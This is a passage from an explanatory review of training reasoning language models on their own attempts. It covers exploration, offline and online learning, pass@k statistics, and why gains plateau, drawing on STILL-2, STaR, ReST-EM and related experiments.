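# Exploration and offline learning in self-improving reasoning models: when the gains level off

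## How a reasoning model trains on its own attempts

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers train such models mostly on mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. One method is to have a language model copy reasoning already written by people or stronger models. These examples are expensive to collect, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that copying them also caps performance at their level. Their model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own attempts instead. The training template specified reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward depended on the format and on whether the final answer was correct. They placed no constraint on the reasoning itself.

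Training a reasoning model on its own attempts is called self-improvement. Its gains tend to level off, and researchers disagree about why. The claim under test is that exploring hard problems keeps improving the model, while offline learning (training on stored attempts) helps mainly in the first rounds. Min, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion from their own training runs in *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*.

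### The training loop

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a repeated cycle of generating attempts, evaluating them and updating the model. The problems have to be chosen first, and each needs a reference answer or a set of tests so that attempts can be marked automatically. This rules out many problems. For example, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) left out proof questions because a proof cannot be marked by comparing final answers. They also left out multiple-choice questions because a model can pick the right option without any useful working.

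The model then attempts each problem several times. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far, so attempts at the same problem differ. The model that generates the attempts is called the policy, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a basic setting of 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per batch.

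Exploration means sampling or steering these attempts to find correct solutions that the policy rarely produces. The simplest method is to sample more rollouts. A trainer can also raise the temperature, a sampling setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, or supply the opening lines of a known solution, as Qu, Setlur and colleagues do in *POPE* (2026). All of these methods take computing time. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which rollouts take from about 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step, which is much of the reason for storing attempts and reusing them.

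Next, a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. For mathematics, the verifier is usually an answer key plus software that recognises 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. For programs it is a set of tests, and for formal mathematics it is a proof checker. Where no such check exists, another model can mark the attempts, or the model can mark its own. An answer key covers only the final answer, so an attempt with faulty reasoning still passes if it ends in the right number. Some trainers therefore add a process reward model, which scores the individual steps.

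The update comes last and changes the model's parameters so that some attempts become more probable and others less. The next batch therefore comes from a slightly different policy. One pass of generating, marking and training is called a round. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) name two conditions for a round to improve the model. Some of the sampled attempts must be good, especially on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and the verifier must reliably separate the good attempts from the rest.

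### How much search a hard problem takes

Suppose the policy solves a given problem with probability p in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

This chance is the problem's pass@k, with k = K. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The formula makes the price of search easy to work out:

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 64 attempts | 512 attempts |
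|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% | 40% |

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs roughly 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. That is 69 attempts at a rate of 1 in 100 and 693 at 1 in 1,000. A training run that stops at 20 attempts per problem will solve most problems in the top row of the table and miss more than four in five of those in the middle row.

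A hard problem is one that the model solves rarely or never within a stated number of attempts. Qu and colleagues formally define a problem as hard for a given starting model if the measured pass@k stays near zero for a sufficiently large k. A problem can also look hard only because the trainer cuts attempts off before the working is finished, so they allow up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They measure pass@k for k up to 128.

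A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have a nonzero success rate, so the claim that it cannot solve the problem means very little without the number of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1.2% on the true success rate after 256 attempts without a success. The same calculation for 20 failures in a row gives an upper bound of almost 14%.

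Measuring pass@k takes some care as well. The obvious method is to measure the success rate and put it into the formula, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations that this gives a biased estimate. The standard remedy is to draw n attempts, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and ask what share of all possible selections of k attempts contains a correct one:

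1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections, of which 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 78%, against 67% from the obvious method. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this estimator is unbiased and that no unbiased one exists when n is smaller than k.

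### Imitation, preference and reinforcement

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts the common kinds of update into one form, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, also use to organise their survey. Leaving aside corrections for length and stability, the change to the parameters is proportional to the average, over all attempts, of

weight × ∇ log π(attempt | problem)

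Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the attempt, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more probable. The update makes the attempt more probable if its weight is positive and less probable if its weight is negative. The methods differ in where the attempts come from, what scores them, and how the scores become weights.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the model's wrong attempts and trains it to imitate the correct ones. This amounts to giving each correct attempt a weight of 1 and each wrong attempt a weight of 0.

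Preference training uses pairs of the model's attempts at the same problem, one better and one worse, typically a correct and an incorrect solution. Each update raises the probability of the better attempt relative to the worse one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning derives the weights from the rewards, and wrong attempts can receive negative ones. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the field speaks of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. The weight, called the advantage, is

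advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

If 2 of the 8 attempts in a group are correct, and a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be +0.875, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rarer in the group. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. Lanchantin et al. and Qu et al. omit this division.

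If all 8 attempts are wrong or all 8 are right, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the group, although generating it takes as much compute as any other. DPO also learns nothing from such groups, because it needs both a correct and a wrong attempt to form a pair. Imitation has nothing to copy when all 8 attempts are wrong, but when all 8 are right it can still copy the 8 solutions, though they add little.

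The search arithmetic therefore also applies to the update. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both correct and incorrect attempts with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, that is over 99% when the model solves the problem half the time, about 8% when it succeeds once in 100 tries, and under 1% when it succeeds once in 1,000.

### From offline to online

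The policy that produced an attempt may have changed by the time the trainer uses it. Lanchantin and colleagues express this as a scale, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. At s = 1, training is online. The current model generates the attempts for every update, which makes them on-policy. When s is infinite, training is offline, and the starting model generates all the attempts beforehand. Values in between, such as 5, 10 or 100, make training semi-online. At s = 100, the generating model falls up to 99 updates behind before the next refresh. Gholipour and colleagues call this distance policy lag.

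Training in rounds fits on the same scale. A round that works through the whole problem set before any refresh has a very large s and is close to offline training, even though each new round brings new attempts. Zeng and colleagues point out that shortening the rounds and carrying the optimizer's internal state over from one to the next gradually turns the procedure into online training.

The age of a stored attempt matters because an older version of the policy generated it. A wrong solution may contain a mistake that the current model no longer makes, and a correct one may be a solution that it now produces every time. PPO and GRPO can correct for this when the attempts are only slightly old. They multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and they clip the ratio to limit the size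 of each policy update.

The kind of update and the age of the attempts are separate choices. *DeepSeekMath* describes offline and online forms of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that weight attempts the same way, and DPO can be offline, online or anywhere in between. Exploration is a third choice. A trainer can sample hundreds of rollouts per problem, store the successes and train the model to imitate them offline, which is both exploration and offline learning. An experiment that compares "exploration" with "offline learning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the training loop it changed.

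### What a plateau can mean

A plateau is a stretch of training that produces no measurable gain for a stated test and budget. On a test of 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so small gains are hard to distinguish from noise. Accuracy can also keep rising on the training problems after it has flattened on unseen ones, which *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats as overtraining.

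Pass@1 and pass@k can also move in opposite directions. If training changes the success rates on a two-problem test from 50% and 1% to 90% and 0%, average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, while average pass@512 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. This can happen because, at large k, average pass@k depends mostly on problems with success rates around 1/k or lower, which barely affect pass@1, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

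Even on a single test, a flat curve may reflect a ceiling or merely a slow approach to one. Khatri and colleagues describe performance R after an amount of computing C by an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting performance, A the ceiling, C_mid the amount of computing that brings half the total gain, and B the steepness. With B = 1, a run has made 90% of its gain at nine times C_mid and 95% at nineteen times. If the total gain is 20 points, going from 90% to 95% more than doubles the computing and adds one point. Other researchers fit a straight line against the logarithm of computing, which has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that both forms closely approximate the course of training over a limited range, so a short run may not show which one it follows.

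When a plateau is real, the cause may lie at any point in the loop:

- Stale attempts: the model trains on solutions and mistakes that no longer match what it produces. More frequent refreshing should then restore progress, with the problems and the verifier unchanged.
- A weak verifier: it passes wrong solutions or rejects right ones, and the update reinforces its errors. More attempts do not cure this, and may give the model more chances to hit on answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.
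- Too little search: hard problems return only failures, and so drop out of the update. Qu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the model sharpens on easy problems and learning on the hard ones halts.
- Problems used up: the model solves most of the pool every time, and the trainer has no harder problems with checkable answers to put in their place.
- A limit set by the starting model: training may only make the model choose more often among strategies it already has. Whether reinforcement learning does more than that is in dispute, and a rise in pass@k does not settle it, since Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting existing strategies can be enough to raise pass@k.

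In practice, it is difficult to tell whether a model fails on a problem because of a limit in the starting model or because of too little search. A model that produces a correct solution once in a million attempts can in principle solve the problem, but it needs about 693,000 attempts at that one problem for a 50% chance of producing a correct solution.

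## The 2024 experiment behind the claim

OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained o1-preview, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, and several research groups tried to reproduce it. One group, at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), built its first system in November 2024, using a separate reward model to guide a tree search through possible solutions. Min and colleagues in that group dropped the design because the reward model did not generalize to other subjects, the search was slow, and they had found no way to keep improving the model through training. The claim about exploration and offline learning comes from their work on the next system, STILL-2 (short for "Slow Thinking with LLMs"), in December 2024.

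### Imitate, explore, retrain

The starting model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The team first trained it to write out long reasoning by imitating about 1,100 solutions from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-Preview. Training on another model's output is called distillation.

The tuned model then explored hard problems with known answers, many of them from mathematical olympiads. For each problem, it sampled up to 20 rollouts, stopping when one reached the right answer. The team discarded short or garbled solutions. From the rest, it favoured those with high perplexity, meaning the model had given them a low probability, because the team expected the model to learn most from these.

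The team retrained the model in two ways. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it trained the original Qwen model each time on the enlarged collection of solutions. Continuing from the previous round's model brought no benefit, perhaps because the collection was so small. For DPO, the team started from the model after the first fine-tuning and paired correct solutions to which the model assigned low probability with wrong ones to which it assigned high probability.

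The team tested the resulting models on three sets of questions. MATH-500, which the team calls MATH-OAI, has 500 competition problems of moderate difficulty. AIME 2024, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems for strong high-school students. From GPQA, the team used 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Training | Distilled solutions | Explored solutions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
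|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 13.3% | 43.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,100 | 0 | 86.0% | 33.3% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,100 | 700 | 87.1% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,100 | 1,600 | 87.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,100 | 1,800 | 89.8% | 40.0% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 1,100 | 300 | 87.2% | 30.0% | 49.5% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 1,100 | 1,000 | 85.4% | 46.7% | 51.0% |
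| Fine-tuning | 3,900 | 0 | 90.2% | 46.7% | 55.1% |

The model trained on 1,100 distilled and 1,800 explored solutions came close to the one trained on 3,900 distilled solutions, with far less material from a stronger model. The explored solutions therefore seem to have been roughly as useful as the extra distilled ones. The table cannot show whether they helped because they were hard to find or simply because there were more of them.

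In a further experiment, Min and colleagues removed the hard mathematics problems (those at AIME or olympiad level) from the training mixture. The model then scored 86.0% on MATH-500 and 33.3% on AIME, the same scores as the model that had not explored at all. Training on the full mixture gave 89.8% and 40.0%. This fits the view that hard problems matter most, but the hard problems also had the longest solutions, so the effect may partly come from length.

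### Testing the conclusion

Min and colleagues conclude that exploration and self-improvement strengthen the model's slow thinking, whereas "improvements from offline learning methods seem to occur primarily in the initial iterations". Despite this contrast, the experiment tested only offline learning, and exploration was part of it, because the model learned from explored solutions only through fine-tuning or DPO on a stored collection. The natural comparison would have been with online reinforcement learning, which the team left for future work because they lacked the computing power.

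The same report is less favourable to exploration in its discussion of the results. It states that gains from iterative training, which used the explored solutions, were often limited to the first rounds.

The table's rows with 700, 1,600 and 1,800 solutions also don't show successive rounds of one model. Exploration took so long that the team pooled correct solutions from many models and runs, then drew the table's explored solutions from that pool. The step from 1,600 to 1,800 seems to have added material from outside mathematics as well. On all three tests, the scores in the 1,600 row match those of a model trained only on mathematics, and the scores in the 1,800 row match those of the model trained on the mixture. The fall on AIME from 46.7% to 40.0% may reflect the new mixture, or it may be due to chance.

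The paper suggests that the rollout limit may have held the model back. With 20 attempts per problem, most problems that the model solves once in 100 tries yield no solution and contribute nothing to training. The paper also reports that the supply of hard problems with known answers runs out after a few rounds. Neither limit is specific to offline learning, since an online method with the same 20 attempts and the same problems would run into both.

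### How much a 30-problem test can show

The model gave one answer to each AIME problem, so the percentages represent small numbers of solved problems. The starting model solved 4. After distillation it solved 10, then 12, 14 and 12 as the number of explored solutions increased.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance in such a score. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. Data noise arises because the examiners could have set other questions of the same kind, and the model would have found some of them easier or harder. For a model with accuracy p that answers N questions once each, the two together give a standard error of

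√(p(1 − p) / N)

With p = 0.4 and N = 30, the standard error is √0.008, or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval around a score of 40% runs from roughly 22% to 58%.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the noise, because both tend to fail on the same hard ones. Across many pairs of models, Wang finds that the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of a single score. On AIME, a difference must therefore reach about 17.5 points, or six problems, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The gain from distillation, from 4 problems to 10, just meets this threshold. The later changes of two problems up or down are smaller than one standard error.

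The best DPO score deserves even more caution. Min and colleagues tried four versions, applying DPO to either the whole response or only the working, each with and without an imitation term. The versions solved 10, 8, 14 and 10 problems, and the main table lists the one with 14. Choosing the best of four by their test scores favours whichever version was lucky. Min and colleagues note that their results fluctuate and ask for more thorough experiments.

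The same formula gives smaller standard errors for the two larger tests, about 1.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.5 on GPQA. As the number of explored solutions increased from 0 to 1,800, scores rose at every step, by a total of 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 8.1 on GPQA, more than two standard errors in each case. STILL-2 is therefore fair evidence that adding explored solutions helped, but poor evidence that the gains levelled off, since that impression depends mostly on AIME.

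### The same group turns to online reinforcement learning

The group ran the missing experiment a few months later. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, March 2025) describes STILL-3, a series of models trained with online reinforcement learning on about 90,000 problems with checkable answers. The team had used a smaller Qwen model to screen the problems, dropping those it solved too often or never. This saved computing time but also removed many of the problems on which the models would have needed to explore most.

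Chen and colleagues compared training settings on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The model reached higher test scores, and its responses kept growing longer, when it trained on on-policy attempts rather than off-policy ones, which an older version of the policy may have produced. Sampling 64 rollouts per problem worked better than sampling 8, but required eight times as much generation. A high sampling temperature gave lower rewards at first and better results later. These findings favour more exploration and fresher data, but they don't settle how this approach compares with offline learning, because both the on-policy and off-policy settings were forms of reinforcement learning that keep generating new attempts.

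The largest run started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model without instruction tuning, and used 16 rollouts per problem. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08% and was still climbing when training stopped. The model trained without solutions from a stronger model and finished below the 46.7% that STILL-2 had reached by imitating 3,900 distilled solutions. The two runs differed in starting model, problems and method, so the gap does not show which method is better.

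Online training also levelled off after several hundred steps. The 7B model's accuracy became hard to improve on both training and test problems, and it did not exceed 30% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 33.3% when trained to imitate 50,000 distilled solutions. The variety of the model's output fell quickly early in training and stayed low. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding variety, but the reward destabilised the model if it was too large and only slowed the decline if it was too small. They suspect that the base model was too weak to explore well, but say that a few hundred steps may also have been too few.

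The best-known result came from a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's solutions. Online reinforcement learning with 8 rollouts per problem raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.67% to 39.33%. With five attempts at each problem, that is an increase from 43 to 59 correct answers out of 150. The model also gained 7.4 and 6.2 points on two tests with about 4,400 and 3,900 problems, far more than chance variation in the choice of questions would explain. Some of the improvement may be specific to the training prompt, because the AIME score dropped to 33.33% when the team added an instruction to reason step by step.

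Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested this model under standard conditions, with ten runs on each AIME exam. It averaged 34.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for its starting model, and 24.0% on AIME 2025, against 22.3%. They judged that it had not improved significantly.

Wang's distinction helps interpret these figures. Individual runs varied by about 5 points, so prediction noise gives the difference between two ten-run averages a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 6-point gain is probably real for those 30 questions, but the 1.7-point gain on the next year's exam is not distinguishable from zero. Rerunning the same test cannot show whether a model has become better at competition mathematics or only at the 2024 questions.

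### Memorised questions and random rewards

One reason to doubt AIME 2024 is that its problems were on the web before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models for memorization by giving them the first 60% of a problem's text and checking whether they could complete the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 and 20% (6 of 30) in AIME 2024. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2024. Neither model completed any problems from AIME 2025 or another newer set.

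*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested dozens of models, including ones from other companies, on competitions soon after they took place, and found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. Contamination remains a suspicion for STILL-2, because Wu and colleagues tested Qwen models with 7 billion parameters rather than 32 billion. If the questions were also in the larger model's training data, part of its gain could come from better recall.

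In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave every attempt a 50% chance of a reward, whatever its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct marking. Rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the flawed rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct marking had a clear advantage. Llama models and the open OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

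Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on changes in a token's probability. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out, because random rewards carry no information about correctness. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token has a probability of 0.85 and the clipping range is 20% either way. If the probability falls below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but allows increases. It would block further increases only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. On balance, random rewards therefore make already likely tokens more likely. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so the bias largely disappears.

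Whether this helps depends on what the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to memorised answers. They generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards produced steady gains. These problems do not fully separate the two explanations, however, because typical tokens in the longer calculations had middling probabilities, and clipping has little effect on such tokens.

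*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on clipping's effect on the spread of the model's choices, and reports training data that are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still treat the question as open. Whatever the cause, a rising score for a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 does not prove that exploration found anything new.

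### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison of exploration and offline learning would start both methods from the same model and first measure that model's accuracy properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers from 2025 and found that most had understated the starting model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model scored below the standard figure for its starting model. The causes were ordinary evaluation errors, such as the wrong prompt format, an unsuitable temperature or an answer checker that missed correct answers. Because of such errors, reinforcement learning can appear to teach reasoning when it has only taught the model to present its answer in a form the checker can detect.

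Both methods also need to use the same problems and the same verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct but differently written answers. Changing the verifier between two training runs could easily outweigh the effect under study.

Giving each run the same amount of computing is harder. Matching runs by number of updates favours exploration, because a run with 64 rollouts per problem generates eight times as much text per update as a run with 8. A fair budget counts all the computing used for generation and training, including failed attempts. With that budget fixed, the experiment should change one part of the loop at a time. A test of data freshness, for example, would keep the number of rollouts constant and vary only how often the generating model is refreshed, as later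 controlled comparisons did. To test exploration, only the number of rollouts would change. Both tests would measure accuracy after every round, along a single continuous sequence of models.

The test set has to be both large and new, and it is hard to get both. Detecting a 5-point gain near 40% accuracy takes nearly 400 problems with one answer each. The four final-answer competitions of 2025 that Balunovic and colleagues used have 130 problems in total, enough to detect a gain of about 8 points. Computer-generated arithmetic can supply thousands of unseen problems, but it tests a narrow skill. Collecting several answers to each problem helps make smaller gains detectable. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, comparing two models question by question and averaging many answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Hochlehnert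 and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME. Shao and colleagues add that the experiment should cover several model families, because if a method works only on Qwen, its success may be due to the model rather than the method.

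## Repeated imitation of the model's own correct solutions

Min and colleagues fine-tuned their model on solutions it had found itself, using a method that dates from 2022. This method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is the simplest way to train a reasoning model on its own attempts, and other groups have tried it over more rounds and on larger tests. In each round, the trainer samples K attempts at every training problem, keeps those that match the answer key, fine-tunes a model on them and uses that model to generate the next attempts.

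### From STaR to ReST-EM

In *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the model a few worked examples and took its single most likely solution to each problem. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, a version of the loop with hints reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for a model trained to give only the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the loop without hints raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%.

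The model eventually stopped solving new training problems. Zelikman and colleagues explain that improvement then ends, because a problem the model fails adds nothing to the training set. Their remedy, which they called rationalization, was to give the model the correct answer to a failed problem as a hint, ask for a solution leading to that answer, and then train the model as if it had found the solution unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, this increased the share of training questions used from 70% to 87% and test accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, it supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the problems and had little effect, perhaps because knowing the result of a calculation does not help much in finding the steps.

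Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, scaled the method up with Google's PaLM 2 models. They dropped rationalization because in early trials it produced many solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning. Instead, they sampled 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept at most 10 correct ones for each.

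ReST-EM, a version of this approach, is named after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, the first step collects correct solutions from the current model, and the second trains on them. Because the generating model stays fixed for a whole round, the method is close to offline training.

### Why the gains shrink

A model that marks its own answers can stall because its marking is unreliable. With an answer key that makes no mistakes, the gains shrink as well. Suppose a training set has three problems, which the model solves 60%, 5% and 0% of the time, and the trainer samples 20 attempts at each:

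| Success rate | Expected correct solutions | Share of the training set | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 1 | 8% | 64% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Of the 13 solutions, 12 come from the problem that the model already solves most often. Suppose that training on them raises the success rates on the first two problems to 90% and 15%. The next round then yields 21 correct solutions, but 18 of them still come from the easiest problem. Average accuracy starts at 22% and cannot rise above 67% unless practice on the first two problems also helps with the third. Such transfer did happen in the addition experiment without hints, where GPT-J generally became good at sums of one length only after mastering sums one digit shorter.

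If the model always solves a problem, the solutions kept for training are a random sample of what it already writes, so imitating them changes nothing on average. In practice, the trainer makes several passes over a small sample, which makes the sampled solutions more likely and other correct ones less likely. The model then loses variety without becoming more accurate.

*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured this imbalance. Over ten rounds on a set of science questions, the model trained 10 to 13 times on easy questions and only once or twice on hard ones. The imbalance persisted: across six datasets, an average of 72% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports a similar bias that grew from round to round in models that reason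 about images.

One remedy is to make more attempts at the hard problems. In the example, the 5% problem needs 240 attempts to yield as many correct solutions as the 60% problem yields in 20. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined a popular training set whose makers had sampled every problem equally often, and found that it had no correct solution for about half of the hardest MATH problems. They built one dataset by sampling each problem until it had 40 correct solutions or reached a limit, and another by collecting more solutions for harder problems. Models trained on either dataset did better than models trained on equally sampled data. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) saves computation by making 2 attempts at each problem, then 10 and then 100 at those that remain unsolved. More attempts don't help if the model's success rate on a problem is actually zero.

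When Koh and colleagues favoured hard problems, the share of accepted solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o, also rose by 9% on average. Their final method therefore mixes in easier problems while the model is weak. It averaged 77.8% across six tests, compared with 75.9% for ordinary random sampling.

### Several rounds against one large round

Singh and colleagues tested whether repeating the loop is worthwhile. The larger of their PaLM 2 models scored 41.0% on the MATH test after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem, all from the starting model, reached 40.3%. Each round of ReST-EM trains only on solutions generated in that round, so the third-round model did better with a third as much data. Three ordinary rounds need about as many attempts as the one large round, so the gain probably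 came from sampling the later attempts from a better model.

The advantage is small, however. On a test of 5,000 problems, a score near 41% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The lead of 1.6 points after three rounds is a little over two standard errors, and the lead after two rounds is only one standard error. Results also vary between training runs. In another experiment, the same team got a slightly worse model from 4,000 training questions than from 2,000, and they could not afford to repeat the runs to measure this variation.

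Most of the gain in test accuracy came in the first round, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily with each round. On APPS, a set of programming problems, test accuracy fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has only 2,342 training problems. If they are right, test accuracy leveled off because there were too few training problems, since the model was still improving on the ones it had.

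The model improved most on questions it initially solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and less on those it solved less often, which fits the three-problem example. It produced a correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 training questions, so about a third of them contributed nothing to training.

These results come from models of 2022 and 2023, which wrote short solutions. Since then, developers have mostly used the method as one stage of a longer pipeline. Koh and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two reasoning models released in January 2025, combine such a stage with reinforcement learning.

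### Restarting or continuing

Each round can fine-tune either the original model or the previous round's model. *STaR* and ReST-EM use the original model and train it on the latest solutions. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on programming and found similar accuracy on APPS, but the model trained from the original did much better on HumanEval, a programming test that it had not been trained for.

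Zeng and colleagues argue for continuing training rather than restarting it, because restarting becomes wasteful when new problems keep arriving, and because *DeepSeekMath* had found that rejection sampling works better with more frequent refreshing. With Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, restarting gave 24.2% on a 500-problem MATH test and continuing gave 24.4%. With the newer Llama 3.1 8B, restarting gave 28.2% and continuing gave 27.2%. The standard error on that test is about 2 points, so these differences are too small to show which method is better.

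Koh and colleagues found that continuing was better on all six of their main tests. On five, the advantage was between 0.5 and 3.8 points. On the sixth, a test of causal reasoning, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%, which accounts for much of the average advantage they report. Continuing also took less computing on average. Continuing therefore seems a reasonable default when the only goal is accuracy on the training task, but restarting may better protect the model's other abilities.

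### Falling variety

Zeng and colleagues investigated why the loop usually stalls after three to five rounds. They trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds of 500 updates each, with 32 attempts per problem. Besides accuracy, they measured the share of distinct equations among the model's correct solutions and the chance that 32 attempts contain at least a given number of different correct solutions. Finding several different correct solutions by luck is harder than finding one.

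When solutions were selected using only the answer key, the variety of equations fell sharply, and the chance of finding several correct solutions rose at first and then declined. In the main comparison, a model trained this way reached a pass@32 of 57.2% on MATH, below the 60.8% of a model trained only on the original solutions, although its pass@1 was 6 points higher. The drop in pass@32 is less than two standard errors, and there was almost no drop on GSM8K, so the evidence that variety fell is stronger than the evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems.

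Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k for every k they tested, usually most at k = 1. They used a larger model and fewer rounds, and they restarted training in each round. Any of these differences could have kept the model's solutions varied.

Zeng and colleagues' remedy, B-STaR, adjusts the sampling settings every round. It adds a process reward model's score to the result of the answer check and keeps the attempts whose total exceeds a threshold, so some attempts with wrong answers can pass. To choose the temperature and the threshold, it tries combinations on 600 training problems and picks the one with the highest average of

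min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n

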